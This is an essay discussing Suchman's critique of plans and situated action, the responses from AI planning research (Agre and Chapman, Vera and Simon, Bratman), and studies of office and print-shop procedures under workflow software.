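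During the action, plans and procedures help people deliberate when something has gone wrong. Here Suchman relies on Dreyfus's reading of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A blind man who is handed a cane can report that it is light, smooth and about three feet long. When he walks with it, he stops noticing the cane and notices the curb. Heidegger calls equipment in smooth use "ready-to-hand". Rules and procedures become relevant when the equipment breaks or goes missing and its user has to stop and reason explicitly about what to do.

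In *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, a University of Oslo lecture note on a chapter of Suchman's book, Svein (2023) describes a problem he had while writing the note. He had been typing without thinking about how Word displays its formatting when formatting marks suddenly appeared throughout his document. He could not find a menu option to remove them, so he contacted technical support, who suggested a sequence of menu choices that ended with unticking a box. He could use the sequence only because he already knew how to open a menu and untick a box. This fits Suchman's view that such procedures presuppose the ordinary practices they help to restore.

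Suchman's thesis, though, proposes that deliberation arises when an activity people normally carry on without reflection becomes problematic. Yet the canoeist above the rapids deliberates before anything has gone wrong, as does anyone planning a wedding. We could call the rapids problematic because they are dangerous, but if "problematic" is that broad, the proposition tells us little about when people plan.

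A plan supplies a ready-made account of the action once it is over, which is why Amerine and Bilmes call instructions "prospective accounts." If the napkin stays dry, the instruction sheet can serve as a report of what the child did, although the child did a great deal that is not on the sheet. Suchman describes the instructions as filtering this extra activity out of the report as noise.

When an experiment failed, the extra activity became interesting again. There was nearly always at least one child who had an explanation. Some children who could not blow large bubbles blamed the brand of soap, and others who could not produce legible invisible writing blamed the paper. According to Amerine and Bilmes, the children sometimes doubted that the instructions were complete, but never that they were correct.

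The instructions even affected what the class thought had happened. In one experiment, dipping a soapy finger into a cup of water was supposed to make pepper on the surface move to the sides. When the first child tried it, some of the pepper moved and some sank. One classmate shouted "success!" while another objected that the pepper was going to the bottom. After the teacher remarked that some had gone each way, the class agreed that the experiment had worked. Another child then predicted that bits of paper would behave like the pepper, but most of the class did not believe it. Some of the paper also moved to the sides and some sank, but the instructions had given no expected result for paper, and the overwhelming view was that the experiment had failed.

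People can also find a plan where there isn't one. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, which Suchman describes, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still took the answers as a deliberate course of advice. When two answers seemed to conflict, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in between and changed his mind, or had some deeper purpose. If people can find a plan behind random answers, they can surely find one behind their own behaviour, so when an action matches a plan afterwards, that is weak evidence that the plan produced it.

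### Three claims about plans

Suchman's claims about plans differ in strength, and the arguments above support some much better than others. The most modest is that plans *underdetermine* action, meaning that many courses of action fit the same plan. She says this when she calls plans "inherently vague", and again when she writes that however precise a prescription is, people still have to work out what to do in a future that nobody has scheduled. The indexicality of language and the children's trouble with "straight" are enough to establish this claim. Most planning researchers could accept it fairly easily, since Sacerdoti's NOAH already left some details open.

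A stronger claim is that people make and interpret plans *within* action. On this view, using a plan is an activity that a theory of action has to explain, so the plan cannot be the whole explanation. Suchman writes that plans are "located in the larger context of some practical activity". In the 1987 book, as Svein quotes it, she adds that the person following an instruction has to find its significance in the situation, not in the instruction itself.

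A career counselling interview recorded by Frederick Erickson and Jeffrey Shultz illustrates this. The counsellor goes through a student's record, asking for last semester's grade in each course. He then moves on to the student's current courses, but his questions sound much the same. When he asks about "English 101", the student does not respond. The counsellor explains that this is a current course, the student nods, and they continue. The counsellor's agenda had two parts, but he and the student both had to work to get from one to the other, and the student could do his share without knowing the agenda.

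The argument about instructions also supports this claim. If every instruction needed another to interpret it, nobody could begin, so at some point people must act on an instruction without consulting another. A planning researcher could accept this and still hold that interpreting an instruction is the same general kind of process as planning and happens inside the actor. The examples in this section do not rule that out.

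The strongest claim is that plans do not control action at all. Suchman comes closest to it in a sentence that Svein places at the head of his note, taken from the end of the 1987 book. She writes that it would seem absurd to claim that a map "in some strong sense" controlled a traveller's movements, and that in the same way "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions". She applies the qualification "in some strong sense" to maps but not to plans. If we apply it to plans too, she is denying only that they fix every detail, which is the modest claim again.

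Without the qualification, the comparison with maps does not support Suchman. Suppose a traveller crosses a river by a bridge marked on his map. If the map had shown a different bridge, he would have gone to that one. The map controlled his route in an ordinary sense, although he decided for himself where to put his feet.

Another argument in the thesis might seem to support the strongest claim. Suchman takes from the philosopher George Herbert Mead the idea that people have to make an object of an action to represent it, so their descriptions of what they are doing always come before or after it. She warns that this part of Mead's theory is controversial and in some ways incoherent. It also fits badly with the example of the shopper, who looks at his list while shopping and turns towards the bacon because of what he reads.

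The claim must also be limited to people, who interpret their plans, because Suchman says that the copier's plan "directly determines the system's behavior".

### When following the steps is the point

A rocket launch countdown is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim. The launch team works through a long list of checks and commands in a set order and at set times, and a reading outside the permitted range can stop the clock. The team does not improvise the order on the day, and often does one check before another only because they are listed that way.

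Suchman could reply that the team still has a lot to interpret. Somebody has to decide whether an odd reading comes from a real fault or a bad sensor, whether a garbled report counts as a "go", and what to do about a delay that the procedure doesn't cover. This is true and supports the two weaker claims. But much of the team's judgment goes into keeping to the list, so it would be strange to cite that judgment as evidence that the list doesn't control what the team does.

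The nearest case to a countdown in Suchman's thesis is the courtroom, where rules set in advance who may ask questions and who must answer. She points out that the people present still have to apply these rules from moment to moment, and that they can argue about what counts as a question or an answer. They can also exploit the rules. In a rape trial recorded by J. Maxwell Atkinson and Paul Drew, the lawyer questioning the witness stayed silent for seven seconds after she agreed that she had been in the woods with the defendant. Nobody else could speak because the next turn was his, and he used the silence to convey to the jury a comment on her answer. Suchman concludes that courtroom rules are a resource for social order, "not a recipe".

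The same example shows how much the rules constrained everyone in the room. The lawyer's silence worked only because the witness could not break it with an explanation. Suchman next quotes a remark by the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff that is even harder to reconcile with the strongest claim. He observes that a speaker with a prepared text sometimes "plows ahead with it", mostly, though rarely totally, ignoring what is happening around him. A text delivered this way does much to determine what the speaker says.

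Suchman seems to have been drawn to the strongest claim because she wanted one account of all purposeful action. She admits that the traditional picture, in which people choose between courses of action by their expected consequences, may at first appear to fit "certain deliberative, instrumental tasks" reasonably well. But she objects that it does not fit walking across a room or driving a car, and that a theory ought to cover these too.

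However, an account can cover all of them without implying that plans have the same influence in each. People interpret their circumstances whether they are steering a canoe or launching a rocket, but the plan determines much more of what a launch team does, partly because carrying out the planned checks is part of the job. A team that skips a required check has made a serious mistake even if the rocket reaches orbit, whereas a canoeist who abandons her planned route and reaches the bottom safely has done what she set out to do.

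## Whether a better program answers the argument

An engineer can accept that instructions are always incomplete and still try to make them more complete by writing programs that allow for more of what might happen. Planning researchers tried several designs, and each requires the designer to know something different before the work begins.

### From a fixed sequence to replanning

The simplest design is a fixed sequence of actions. The box-pushing robot would drive to the box and push it through the doorway without checking anything on the way. Its designer must know where everything will be at the start, what each action will do, and that nobody will move anything in the meantime. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, an MIT memo revised in 1990, point out that the first planning programs worked in simulated worlds that met all these conditions. By the late 1980s, researchers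 widely accepted that a robot in a real room could not work this way.

The chance that all of a procedure's assumptions hold can fall quickly as steps are added. Suppose a procedure has twenty steps, each relying on an assumption that holds with probability 0.98. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.98^20, or about 67%. This result depends heavily on independence. If a single fact, such as whether the robot's floor plan was up to date, settled all twenty assumptions, they would all hold 98% of the time.

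A plan with branches allows for some variation. If the door is closed, the robot opens it; otherwise it carries on. The designer has to know which conditions may vary, how the robot can detect each one, and what it should do in each case. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 possible cases, and twenty make more than a million. She seldom has to write a branch for every case, because most conditions matter at only one or two steps. But she can safely leave cases out only if she knows which conditions affect each other.

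A *policy* gives an action for every state the robot could be in. The action does not depend on how the robot got there, so if somebody moves the box, the robot continues from the new state. The designer does not have to predict what will happen, but she has to decide which features make up a state and supply a suitable action for each combination of them. The photocopier's help system came close to being a small policy, since it chose each display from the copier's current state and kept no record of what had led to it.

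In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg argued that policies of this kind, which Marcel Schoppers had called universal plans, were almost always a bad idea. If a policy must map every possible set of sensor readings to an action, its expected size grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this is true of arbitrary mappings, but that real tasks are not arbitrary. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A program can also store a little information about what it has seen so far, which Ginsberg's definition ruled out.

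Chapman supported his reply with a program named Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can form about 10^56 arrangements, yet the circuit that chose Blockhead's actions had only 152 logic gates. Blockhead's visual system kept track of a few points in the scene with movable markers. The program found a block with the letter it needed, moved whatever was on top of that block to the table one piece at a time, and added the block to the copy. It never registered what the other blocks were, because that made no difference to the job.

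Chapman calls Blockhead a trivial system that he wrote in a day, and its visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. But it still answers the argument about size, because a compact policy can cover an enormous number of states if the designer knows which differences between them are safe to ignore.

Replanning on failure requires less foresight about what can go wrong. The robot compares each action's result with the expected one and makes a new plan when they differ. STRIPS and PLANEX together already did this, as far as Shakey's sensors allowed. The designer needs to specify what counts as success at each step, provide sensors that can detect departures from it, and supply a model accurate enough for replanning.

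If the robot recovers from 80% of the failures in the earlier example, the chance of an unrecovered failure at each step drops from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole procedure succeeds about 92% of the time. This again assumes that steps fail independently, and that a recovery leaves the robot no worse off for the next step. With recovery, a hundred-step procedure is about as likely to succeed as a twenty-step procedure without it.

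Vera and Simon describe a more developed example called Phoenix, which fights simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Each bulldozer has quick reflexes that move it away from approaching flames. The slower planning component detects the detour only when it runs a routine status check, then works out new actions or selects a different plan. The reflexes operate on a timescale of seconds, and the plans on one of up to a few hours.

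Agre and Chapman's main objection to replanning is that failure is only one reason to change a plan. In one example, a person is about to walk through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. A closed door would make the plan fail. A pen on a desk just outside the kitchen would make the trip unnecessary, but the plan could still succeed, so a program that replans only after a failure would walk past the pen. They compare this to a driver who changes direction only after hitting something.

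### Conditions that nobody represented

All of these designs are limited by what the program represents. It chooses its action from its sensor readings, its stored model and any record it keeps of earlier events. If two situations differ only in something it does not represent, it will treat them alike. If they call for different actions, it will do the wrong thing in at least one. Adding branches or replanning faster can't change this, because both use the same representation.

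Suppose the floor between the two rooms has just been painted and the robot's model has no entry for wet paint. The robot pushes the box through the doorway and ruins the floor, but every check confirms that the box has moved as expected, so the robot never replans. Similarly, Blockhead would take apart somebody's half-finished word if those blocks were on top of the one it needed.

A program can sometimes detect the effect of a condition that it does not represent, so the limit is narrower than it may seem. If somebody has nailed the box to the floor, the robot can detect that the box has not moved, even though its model has no entry for nails. It may still be unable to recover. According to its model, pushing a box moves it, so replanning from the same state may well produce the same plan, and the robot may keep pushing until somebody stops it. The photocopier users who kept closing the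 wrong cover got into a similar loop.

The 92% figure therefore needs qualifying, because the 80% recovery rate is an average and will be close to zero for failures the program cannot detect. If a quarter of all failures are of this kind and the robot recovers from 80% of the rest, the overall chance of success falls to about 85%. The assumption that steps fail independently is also least plausible for these failures, because a condition the designer overlooked may affect every step in the same room.

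Writers on both sides accept that the programs they discuss can fail in unfamiliar situations. Chapman and Agre built Pengi, a game-playing program, and Chapman says one of the best criticisms of it is that it is blind to certain kinds of novel situation. Vera and Simon write that if the environment produces surprises that a system cannot recognise, the system will probably ignore them or behave inappropriately. They also report that the researchers who built Navlab, a self-driving road vehicle, had earlier made robots that navigated offices and classrooms. Those robots failed badly outdoors, and the team had to rethink every aspect of the task.

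People also fail to respond to things they cannot perceive, but they can often start paying attention to something their plan left out, as the copier's users did when they noticed that an instruction said to *slide* the cover. A program that learns can also acquire distinctions that its designer never listed. Chapman suggested that learning from practice might remove Pengi's blindness, and Vera and Simon thought that learning was the real challenge in building such programs. The argument about unrepresented conditions therefore applies most clearly to programs whose designers fix the representation in advance, and it does not rule out a program that could notice something new.

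### Plans as communication

Suchman's critics also wanted to know what would replace the planning model. Ivan Leudar of the University of Manchester, who reviewed her 1987 book in *Book reviews*, accepted her criticism but asked how situated actions come to be rational without deliberation. He thought "we just do it" was not an adequate answer. Agre and Chapman, who credit Suchman with introducing them to ethnomethodology, tried to answer the question by building programs.

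Their memo contrasts plans as programs with plans as communication. On the first view, the planner has to be clever, but the mechanism that executes the plan can be simple, and it returns control to the planner when something goes wrong. On the second view, using a plan is like following directions someone gave in ordinary language. The second view is essentially Suchman's idea of a plan as a resource, with more attention to what kind of machine could use one.

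They give several reasons besides the unpredictability of the world to doubt the first view. Chapman proved in 1987 that some of the computations involved in making such plans are intractable, and the results get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. If the mechanism is simple, the planner also has to spell everything out, including details that would be better settled by looking. And the mechanism has to connect the words of the plan with objects. An instruction to put block A on block B is easy to carry out if every block has a bar code, but finding the right suitcase at an airport can take a lot of knowledge.

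To illustrate the second view, they gave directions to three people who did not know the area. The route ran from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were to go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right, where the station would be on the left. The directions did not mention a fence that walkers have to go around or a parking lot that someone might mistake for a street. Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, which bothered the walkers, but all three had no difficulty with the route.

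The directions worked because only one hill was visible from the crossing, so anyone who had got that far would know which hill was meant. Agre and Chapman propose that all plans rely on countless shared understandings like this one, even when a person makes a plan for herself. One short walk by three people is not enough evidence to establish a claim about all plans.

### Pengi and Sonja

Agre and Chapman thought a theory of plan use needs a theory of what people do without plans, and they built Pengi to study this. The program played Pengo, an arcade game in which a penguin moves around a maze of ice cubes while bees chase it. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking an ice cube at it, and a kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something.

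In one situation they describe, no cube is in line with the bee. But if the penguin kicks a certain cube to the right, that cube will stop against another one and be in line with the bee. A conventional planner would make a four-step plan: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube, and kick it again. The program carrying out the plan would have to keep checking that the bee had not wandered off and that no other bee had disturbed the cubes.

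Pengi may make the same four moves without storing them as a sequence, so it has no plan to abandon if the bee moves away. Its visual system searches the screen for arrangements that suggest an action. If it finds a cube that would stop in line with the bee after one kick, Pengi sends the penguin towards it. Once the cube is in line and the penguin is next to it, Pengi detects this new arrangement and kicks. A plan-following program makes the last kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because the kick will probably kill the bee.

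Pengi also describes objects by their relation to what it is doing, as in *the-bee-I-am-chasing*. This description can refer to different bees at different times, so one rule covers them all. A conventional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34.

Agre and Chapman say that Pengi plays "a pretty decent game" and sometimes combines its behaviours usefully in ways they had not anticipated, but it also does silly things in situations they had not yet provided for. Pengi shows that complicated, goal-directed behaviour does not require a stored plan, at least in a fast game where almost everything relevant is on the screen, but not that people act in the same way. Agre and Chapman accept that many activities need plans, and suggest that a harder version of Pengo might require Pengi to consult a plan, probably one expressed in something very like ordinary language.

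They looked for evidence of how this might work in videotapes of pairs playing cooperative arcade games. When one player said "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left immediately, and neither player treated this as disobedience. Sometimes there was no opening on the left yet, or a monster was waiting behind a door on the right and the player turned right to kill it first. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. If there was no left turn but an obviously correct right turn, the player might assume that her partner had said the wrong word and turn right without comment.

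Chapman later built Sonja, a program that plays a similar game on its own but can also use advice from a human onlooker. The advice affects Sonja's choice between actions that already make sense in the current state of the game, rather than starting a stored routine that runs to completion. Sonja can also hold a piece of advice until something it could refer to appears on the screen. This is a small-scale example of a plan used as a resource. But Chapman chose in advance which instructions Sonja could use and how each could affect its choices, so Sonja could interpret advice flexibly only within those limits.

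### Vera and Simon's reply

In a 1993 article in *Cognitive Science*, Vera and Simon defended the view that intelligence consists in processing symbols. They thought that Suchman, Agre, Chapman and others had set up a false opposition, since programs like Pengi were themselves symbol systems. They use *symbol* to mean a pattern that denotes something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement, and that a system can compare with other patterns. A symbol need not be a word, and the person or machine using it need not be aware of it.

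By this definition, *the-bee-I-am-chasing* is clearly a symbol. Agre and Chapman had distinguished such descriptions from traditional symbols because the descriptions have no fixed object. Vera and Simon reply that "she" and "that block" have no fixed object either, and nobody would call them nonsymbolic. They add that Pengi needs rules written in advance for every possible state of the game.

They also show that an ordinary symbolic program can act in a situated way. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a person moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by breaking the main goal into subgoals and storing those it has not yet achieved. It never checks the pegs, so it cannot recover if someone moves a disk.

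A second program stores no list of subgoals. It looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if it can. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move that one instead, and repeats this until it finds a move it can make. It checks the pegs again after every move, so interruptions do not matter. Vera and Simon conclude that this program meets every reasonable test of situated action and is still plainly symbolic.

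Vera and Simon's reply about plans is separate from their reply about symbols. Suchman had written that once you are in the rapids in a canoe, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. Vera and Simon answer that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids. In their view, a good plan includes a rough route and ways of getting back to it. Expert canoeists steer around an unexpected rock first, then aim to return to the route. Vera and Simon think the most important benefit of such a plan is that it reduces the number of emergencies.

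Most plans, they say, are *strategies* that determine each action from current information about the situation, rather than fixed sequences. A chess master may look many moves ahead to choose the next one, but works out the position again after the opponent replies. Navlab also combined planning with rapid response. In one version, a neural network trained on a human driver's steering kept the vehicle on the road, but it could not determine that a left turn was needed to reach a destination. At such points, another part of the system handed control to a program that followed a route on a map. The route controlled where Navlab went but did not specify the steering wheel's movements.

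Like the example of the traveller and the bridge on his map, this is a good answer to the claim that plans never control action. It is a much weaker answer to Suchman's more modest claims that plans leave action underdetermined and that people have to interpret them. Vera and Simon accept the first claim when they write that plans are almost always abstract and need lower-level detail before they can be carried out. They also say that if their opponents mean only that behaviour involves more than internal planning, "the symbolic approach has never disagreed".

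Their argument about Pengi is correct by their own definition of "symbol", but that definition is so broad that it includes the information in DNA. Using symbols in this sense does not show whether Pengi has a plan. That depends on how a plan is defined, even if both sides agree about every circuit in Pengi. Pengi's rules might count as a strategy by their broad definition of the term, because the rules determine each action from the current state of the game. By Agre and Chapman's definition, Pengi has no plan, because it contains no description of the four moves it is going to make.

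### Suchman's response, and where the two sides talk past each other

Suchman replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Suchman (1995) returned to her general position in a later dispute about the work of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, whom Vera and Simon had also criticised. She complained that readers usually reduced her argument to the claim that "generalization of any kind is impossible", which refutes itself. She accepted that general formulations exist, are useful and have consequences for particular occasions, and she asked how people produce them as general.

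Vera and Simon were asking a different question, about what kind of mechanism inside a person or machine could produce intelligent behaviour. The answers to the two questions need not conflict. A complete account of the symbols in a canoeist's brain would not explain how a group of canoeists agree on a route or decide afterwards whether they kept to it, nor would an account of their conversation explain how any of them steers.

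The two sides also mean different things by a plan. Suchman usually means a description that someone can state, consult or cite, such as a route or a set of instructions. Vera and Simon include strategies that an expert has learned so well that she is no longer aware of them. When Suchman contrasts a canoeist's plan with the canoeist's embodied skills, they count much of the skill as part of the plan, which makes it easy for them to show that the plan controls the canoe. Suchman's distinction is still useful, though, because a canoeist can explain her route to a beginner in a minute but can't pass on her skills that way.

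William Clancey, in a response to Vera and Simon also published in 1993, thought they had made a similar mistake about symbols. He called it a category error to assume that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people create and use. A person can look at a map, turn it around and argue with a companion about what it shows, but nobody does this with a pattern of neural activity. Vera and Simon could accept this difference and still maintain that both are patterns that denote something, so Clancey's objection shows that their category is very broad, but not that it is empty.

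Suchman had distinguished two senses of "model" in her thesis, which could have prevented some of the confusion. In the loose sense, a plan models an action just by standing for it, so that people can think about the action before they act. In the strict sense, a model has the same structure as the thing it represents, as the parts of a DNA model correspond to the parts of the molecule. Her objection applies to the strict sense, because the steps of a plan need not match the parts of the action. Vera and Simon's canoeist needs a plan only in the loose sense, one that represents a route and affects how she steers.

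### Bratman's partial plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* gives an account of plans that partly supports each side. People have limited time to think, so they cannot work out the best action at every moment. They also need to coordinate their own actions over time and with other people. Bratman argues that they manage by committing to *partial* plans, which settle some questions and leave others open.

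Suppose a woman in London decides on Monday to attend a meeting in Oslo on Friday. She has not chosen a flight or a hotel, but the decision already affects her thinking. She now has to work out how to get there. The decision also rules out options that do not fit, so she declines a dinner invitation in London for Friday evening without comparing the dinner with the meeting. The decision is fairly stable too. She does not ask herself every morning whether to go, though she would reconsider if someone cancelled the meeting.

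On this account, a plan can control action without specifying it. It limits what a person deliberates about, and she fills in the details when she knows more. Bratman can therefore agree with Suchman that vagueness is useful, and with Vera and Simon that plans affect what people do. A canoeist who has decided to take the left channel no longer thinks about the right one, although her plan does not specify any of the strokes. Computer scientists based *belief-desire-intention* systems on Bratman's theory. These systems give a program commitments that it keeps until it has reason to drop them.

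Bratman's account reconciles Vera and Simon's view with the claim that plans underdetermine action. It also allows that people interpret plans as they act, though it does not explain how. For example, the woman has to recognise that Friday's dinner conflicts with the meeting, and the person following Agre's directions has to recognise the hill. But the account is incompatible with the claim that plans do not control action at all. If the woman's commitment to go to Oslo had no influence on what she did, it would not be a commitment in Bratman's sense.

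Bratman's account also brings back the problem of unanticipated situations in a different form. A commitment saves time only if the person does not keep reconsidering it, but she needs to reconsider when something important changes. Checking whether every change is important would use up the time she had saved, so she has to rely on habits of noticing. A rule that listed the changes worth noticing would face the same difficulty as a branching plan. He explains why such habits are reasonable and judges them by how well they serve a person over time, but this leaves open how anyone notices a change that is not on the list.

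Bratman's plans also differ from Suchman's in that they are states of mind, whereas many of hers are documents or things that people say. A person isn't committed to a written procedure until they adopt it, and two people who adopt it may have different ideas of what it leaves open. Bratman's theory explains what a plan does for someone who has adopted it, which is only part of what happens when one person writes instructions for another.

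### What evidence could separate the positions

No experiment will settle whether people are symbol systems in Vera and Simon's sense, because almost any mechanism that could produce human behaviour would count as one. Evidence is more useful for answering the questions about plans.

One way to test how far plans control action is to change the plan while keeping the situation and the person's abilities the same. An experimenter could give comparable groups of canoeists different routes down the same rapids and record where they go. The plans control action to the extent that the canoeists' courses differ in the way the routes do. If the canoeists all end up in the same channel whichever route they were given, the water and their skills explain more. The plan's effect would probably vary from task to task. Researchers can run a similar test on language-model agents by editing the text of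 their plans.

The opposite test is to keep the plan and change the situation without telling the person. In the Tower of Hanoi, someone following a stored list of subgoals should go wrong if a disk has been moved, at least until she checks the pegs, while someone who chooses each move by looking should hardly be affected. Vera and Simon report that beginners often use some version of the looking strategy and tend to switch to stored subgoals as they become more skilled. This fits badly with the idea that planning is mainly for beginners or for moments when something has gone wrong. But the Tower of Hanoi is a small puzzle that never changes by itself, and skill at running rapids may well develop differently.

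Jill Larkin, a cognitive scientist whose work Vera and Simon describe, studied people making coffee and recorded 100 errors. Seventy occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. This suggests that people relied more on what they could see than on a mental record of the steps they had completed. But Larkin also wrote a symbolic program that worked from visible objects in the same way, so the evidence does not favour Suchman over Vera and Simon.

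A third test would give the same instructions to readers with different background knowledge, as happened by accident when the third-graders read the word "straight". Hardly anyone in the dispute would now deny that the results can differ, but the test can show how much a particular procedure leaves its reader to work out, and so which readers can use it safely.

To test rigorously whether a better program could answer Suchman's argument, an experimenter would have to give a program and some competent people the same procedure, then introduce a condition that neither the procedure's author nor the program's designer had provided for. If the program noticed and dealt with many different conditions of this kind about as often as the people did, the difference that Suchman found between people and the copier would not be a difference between people and machines in general. The experimenter would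 also need to know that the conditions were new to the program, which is fairly easy to check if someone wrote all of its rules by hand and much harder if it learned from examples.

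## What happened when workplaces made procedures binding

The people Suchman recorded at the copier could ignore its instructions and lost only time when they did. Employees have less freedom, because an organisation can require them to follow a procedure and can inspect the records afterwards. By 1980 computer scientists also hoped to write office procedures into software. Several researchers watched people work under binding procedures like these.

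### The missing page of an invoice

In the summer of 1979, before she studied the copier, Suchman taped conversations in an accounting office that paid bills for several facilities of a large corporation. At the time, nobody had managed to specify even routine clerical work as procedures for a computer. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), Suchman traces part of the difficulty to the word "procedure", which means a fixed sequence of operations to a programmer but which office workers used more loosely, for a partial list of things they might do and results they wanted.

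The office's procedure for paying a bill began with a purchase order, and copies went to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office. The receiving department marked off the items as they arrived and sent accounting a copy of the marked list. When the supplier's invoice came, a clerk matched it with the purchase order and the marked list and checked the prices, quantities, tax and account numbers. If everything agreed, the office paid the bill and filed all three documents behind a copy of the cheque. When an order arrived in instalments, the clerk noted each payment in the margin of the purchase order.

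One day a past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The office could not simply pay it, because it first had to establish that the supplier's claim was legitimate. The purchase order was missing, and any notes in its margin were missing with it. The other documents did not agree:

| Items | Received? | Record of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Invoice in the paid file |
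| 8 | Yes | Invoice in the paid file, attached to packing slips for items 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | Yes | None |
| 6, 7 | Yes | None; the supplier says this is the final payment |

The company seemed to owe money for six items, but the supplier was asking for payment on only two. The clerk, whom Suchman calls K, and her supervisor, R, agreed that there must be another payment somewhere, and R began searching the supplier's whole folder. K kept studying the documents they already had. The supplier had told her that a number on the past-due invoice marked it as the third for this order. The invoices for items 3 and 8 would be the first two, which would rule out another bill. R did not pursue this and asked about the missing purchase order instead.

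Then K noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only the second page. It listed three units at $156, but the tax was $117, which would be 25% even if each unit cost $156. The tax had to cover other items, listed on a first page that nobody had. The packing slips showed which items these were, and the office had already paid for them. R told K to call the supplier and propose an exchange, in which the office would pay for items 6 and 7 and the supplier would send the first page.

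The procedure requires a complete set of documents before payment. K and R acted as though the record were complete and arranged to fill the gap later. Once page one arrived, the file would show an orderly series of payments, apart from the missing purchase order, and little sign of the search. Suchman concludes that clerks produce the order in their records, and that standard procedures specify "what things should come to, and not necessarily how they should arrive there". She denies that the clerks were faking. The office had to be able to show any auditor why it had paid a bill, and its staff met that obligation by putting the record in order.

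### A print shop under contract

Nothing stopped K and R from paying first and completing the file later. A *workflow system*, software that represents a procedure and routes, prompts or enforces its steps, can make this kind of adjustment much harder. In *Workflow From Within and Without* (1995), Bowers, Button and Sharrock studied one at a British printing firm with more than 2,000 employees. The firm had taken over the print rooms of a government organisation, which they call the Department. The contract required the firm to capture data from the shop floor in real time and to attend monthly meetings where the Department inspected the reports. They observed the system, which they call PRINTFLOW PF2, at two sites in northern England and one in London.

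The staff already had ways to keep work moving. A copy of the order form, called a docket, travelled with each job in a see-through jacket. Jobs went into each operator's in-tray in order of delivery date, but operators seldom did them in that order. An operator might look for a job of several thousand plain copies, start it, and scan the next few jobs into the machine's memory while it ran. A long run could also keep a machine busy over lunch if one operator started it and another finished it.

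Staff sometimes began a job before the order arrived, which Bowers and colleagues call jumping the gun. For example, staff could print the covers of a monthly report before they had its contents, and complete an order form afterwards. They also watched and listened to each other's work. A change in a machine's pitch could mean its paper was running out, and somebody nearby would refill it. At one northern site, a large window separated the shop floor from the counter where Mary served customers. She was given jobs she could put down at any moment. An operator with too much to do could catch her eye through the window and pass her some work if she nodded.

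PF2 added keypads around the shop floor. To start a process such as copying or binding, an operator entered her name and the job number. When she finished, she identified herself and the job again and entered the materials she had used and wasted. The software represented a job as a series of processes, each with one operator, and an operator could not start a second process while her first was open. PF2 did not control the printing machines, so staff could still print whatever they liked, but the firm needed a record of any work it wanted to charge for.

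A job that staff had started early had no number, so they could not record it. An operator who scanned documents during a long run could not record the scanning, although the firm wanted to bill for it separately because it took so much labour. When three people shared a job, they had to decide which of them would appear to have done it. Recording a job of two copies took about as long as recording one of twenty thousand. Entering a complicated job could take several minutes, and some operators got through tens of jobs a day.

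The London site dealt with this using features already in PF2. A "labour charge" let an operator record a job after finishing it, even if another process was open, as long as she had noted the time herself. A "gang job" let her enter the materials for several jobs together. The site had worked overtime every week since the contract began. It had emptied its in-trays during the working day only once in six months, after PF2 had been down for three days.

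The northern sites tried similar workarounds and then stopped using the keypads. They still registered jobs at the start of the day, but operators wrote what they had done on the dockets, and one administrative worker entered these notes into PF2 at the end of the day or the next morning. The firm could give the Department its reports, but it lost the up-to-the-minute view of stock and progress that PF2 was meant to provide.

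PF2 arrived at the same time as the contract, so the Department's workload may explain some of London's overtime. The three-day failure is better evidence against the system, though it happened only once. Bowers and colleagues do not compare how much work each site completed. They think PF2 could still be a reasonable solution for a firm that counted the extra work as a cost when bidding.

They attribute the trouble to a mismatch between what PF2 represented and what the staff had to organise. PF2 represented the stages of a single job well enough to match the firm's own quality standards. But the operators had to decide what to do next among many jobs that arrived with little notice, and they did this partly by combining and interrupting processes, which PF2's model did not allow.

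### Suchman and Winograd on labelled messages

Bowers and colleagues describe PF2 as a "technology of accountability", Suchman's term for a system that documents what people do so that others can hold them to it. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Suchman had applied the term to The Coordinator, a message system based on the work of the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores.

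The Coordinator relied on *speech act theory*, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed from the observation that people do things by speaking. Someone who writes "I'll send it by Friday" makes a promise as well as conveying information. Winograd and Flores thought that people at work were often only dimly aware of such commitments. Users of The Coordinator chose a type for each message from a short list, wrote the content in ordinary language and entered how it related in time to other messages. The program could then track the exchange through a diagram of possible states, from request to promise to completion, and warn of potential breakdowns.

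Suchman objected that the meaning of a message is not always settled when its author sends it. Conversation analysts had shown that a listener's response can shape what a speaker turns out to have meant. A person who writes "It would be good to have the figures soon" may be making a request or only thinking aloud, and may prefer to see how her colleague takes it. If she has to label the message, she must decide which it is before her colleague responds.

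Suchman also argued that categories are a means of control. Harvey Sacks had written about teenagers who called themselves hotrodders and decided among themselves who deserved the name, instead of accepting the adults' category of "teenager". The Coordinator's users had to describe their own intentions in categories that its designers had chosen for the users' improvement. Suchman compared this to Michel Foucault's account of how eighteenth-century armies trained soldiers' bodies. She noticed that Flores and his colleagues recommended the system as a cure for a "panicked, confused atmosphere", yet reported that it worked best where people were already confident of their position and power. She therefore saw it as a tool for reproducing the existing order.

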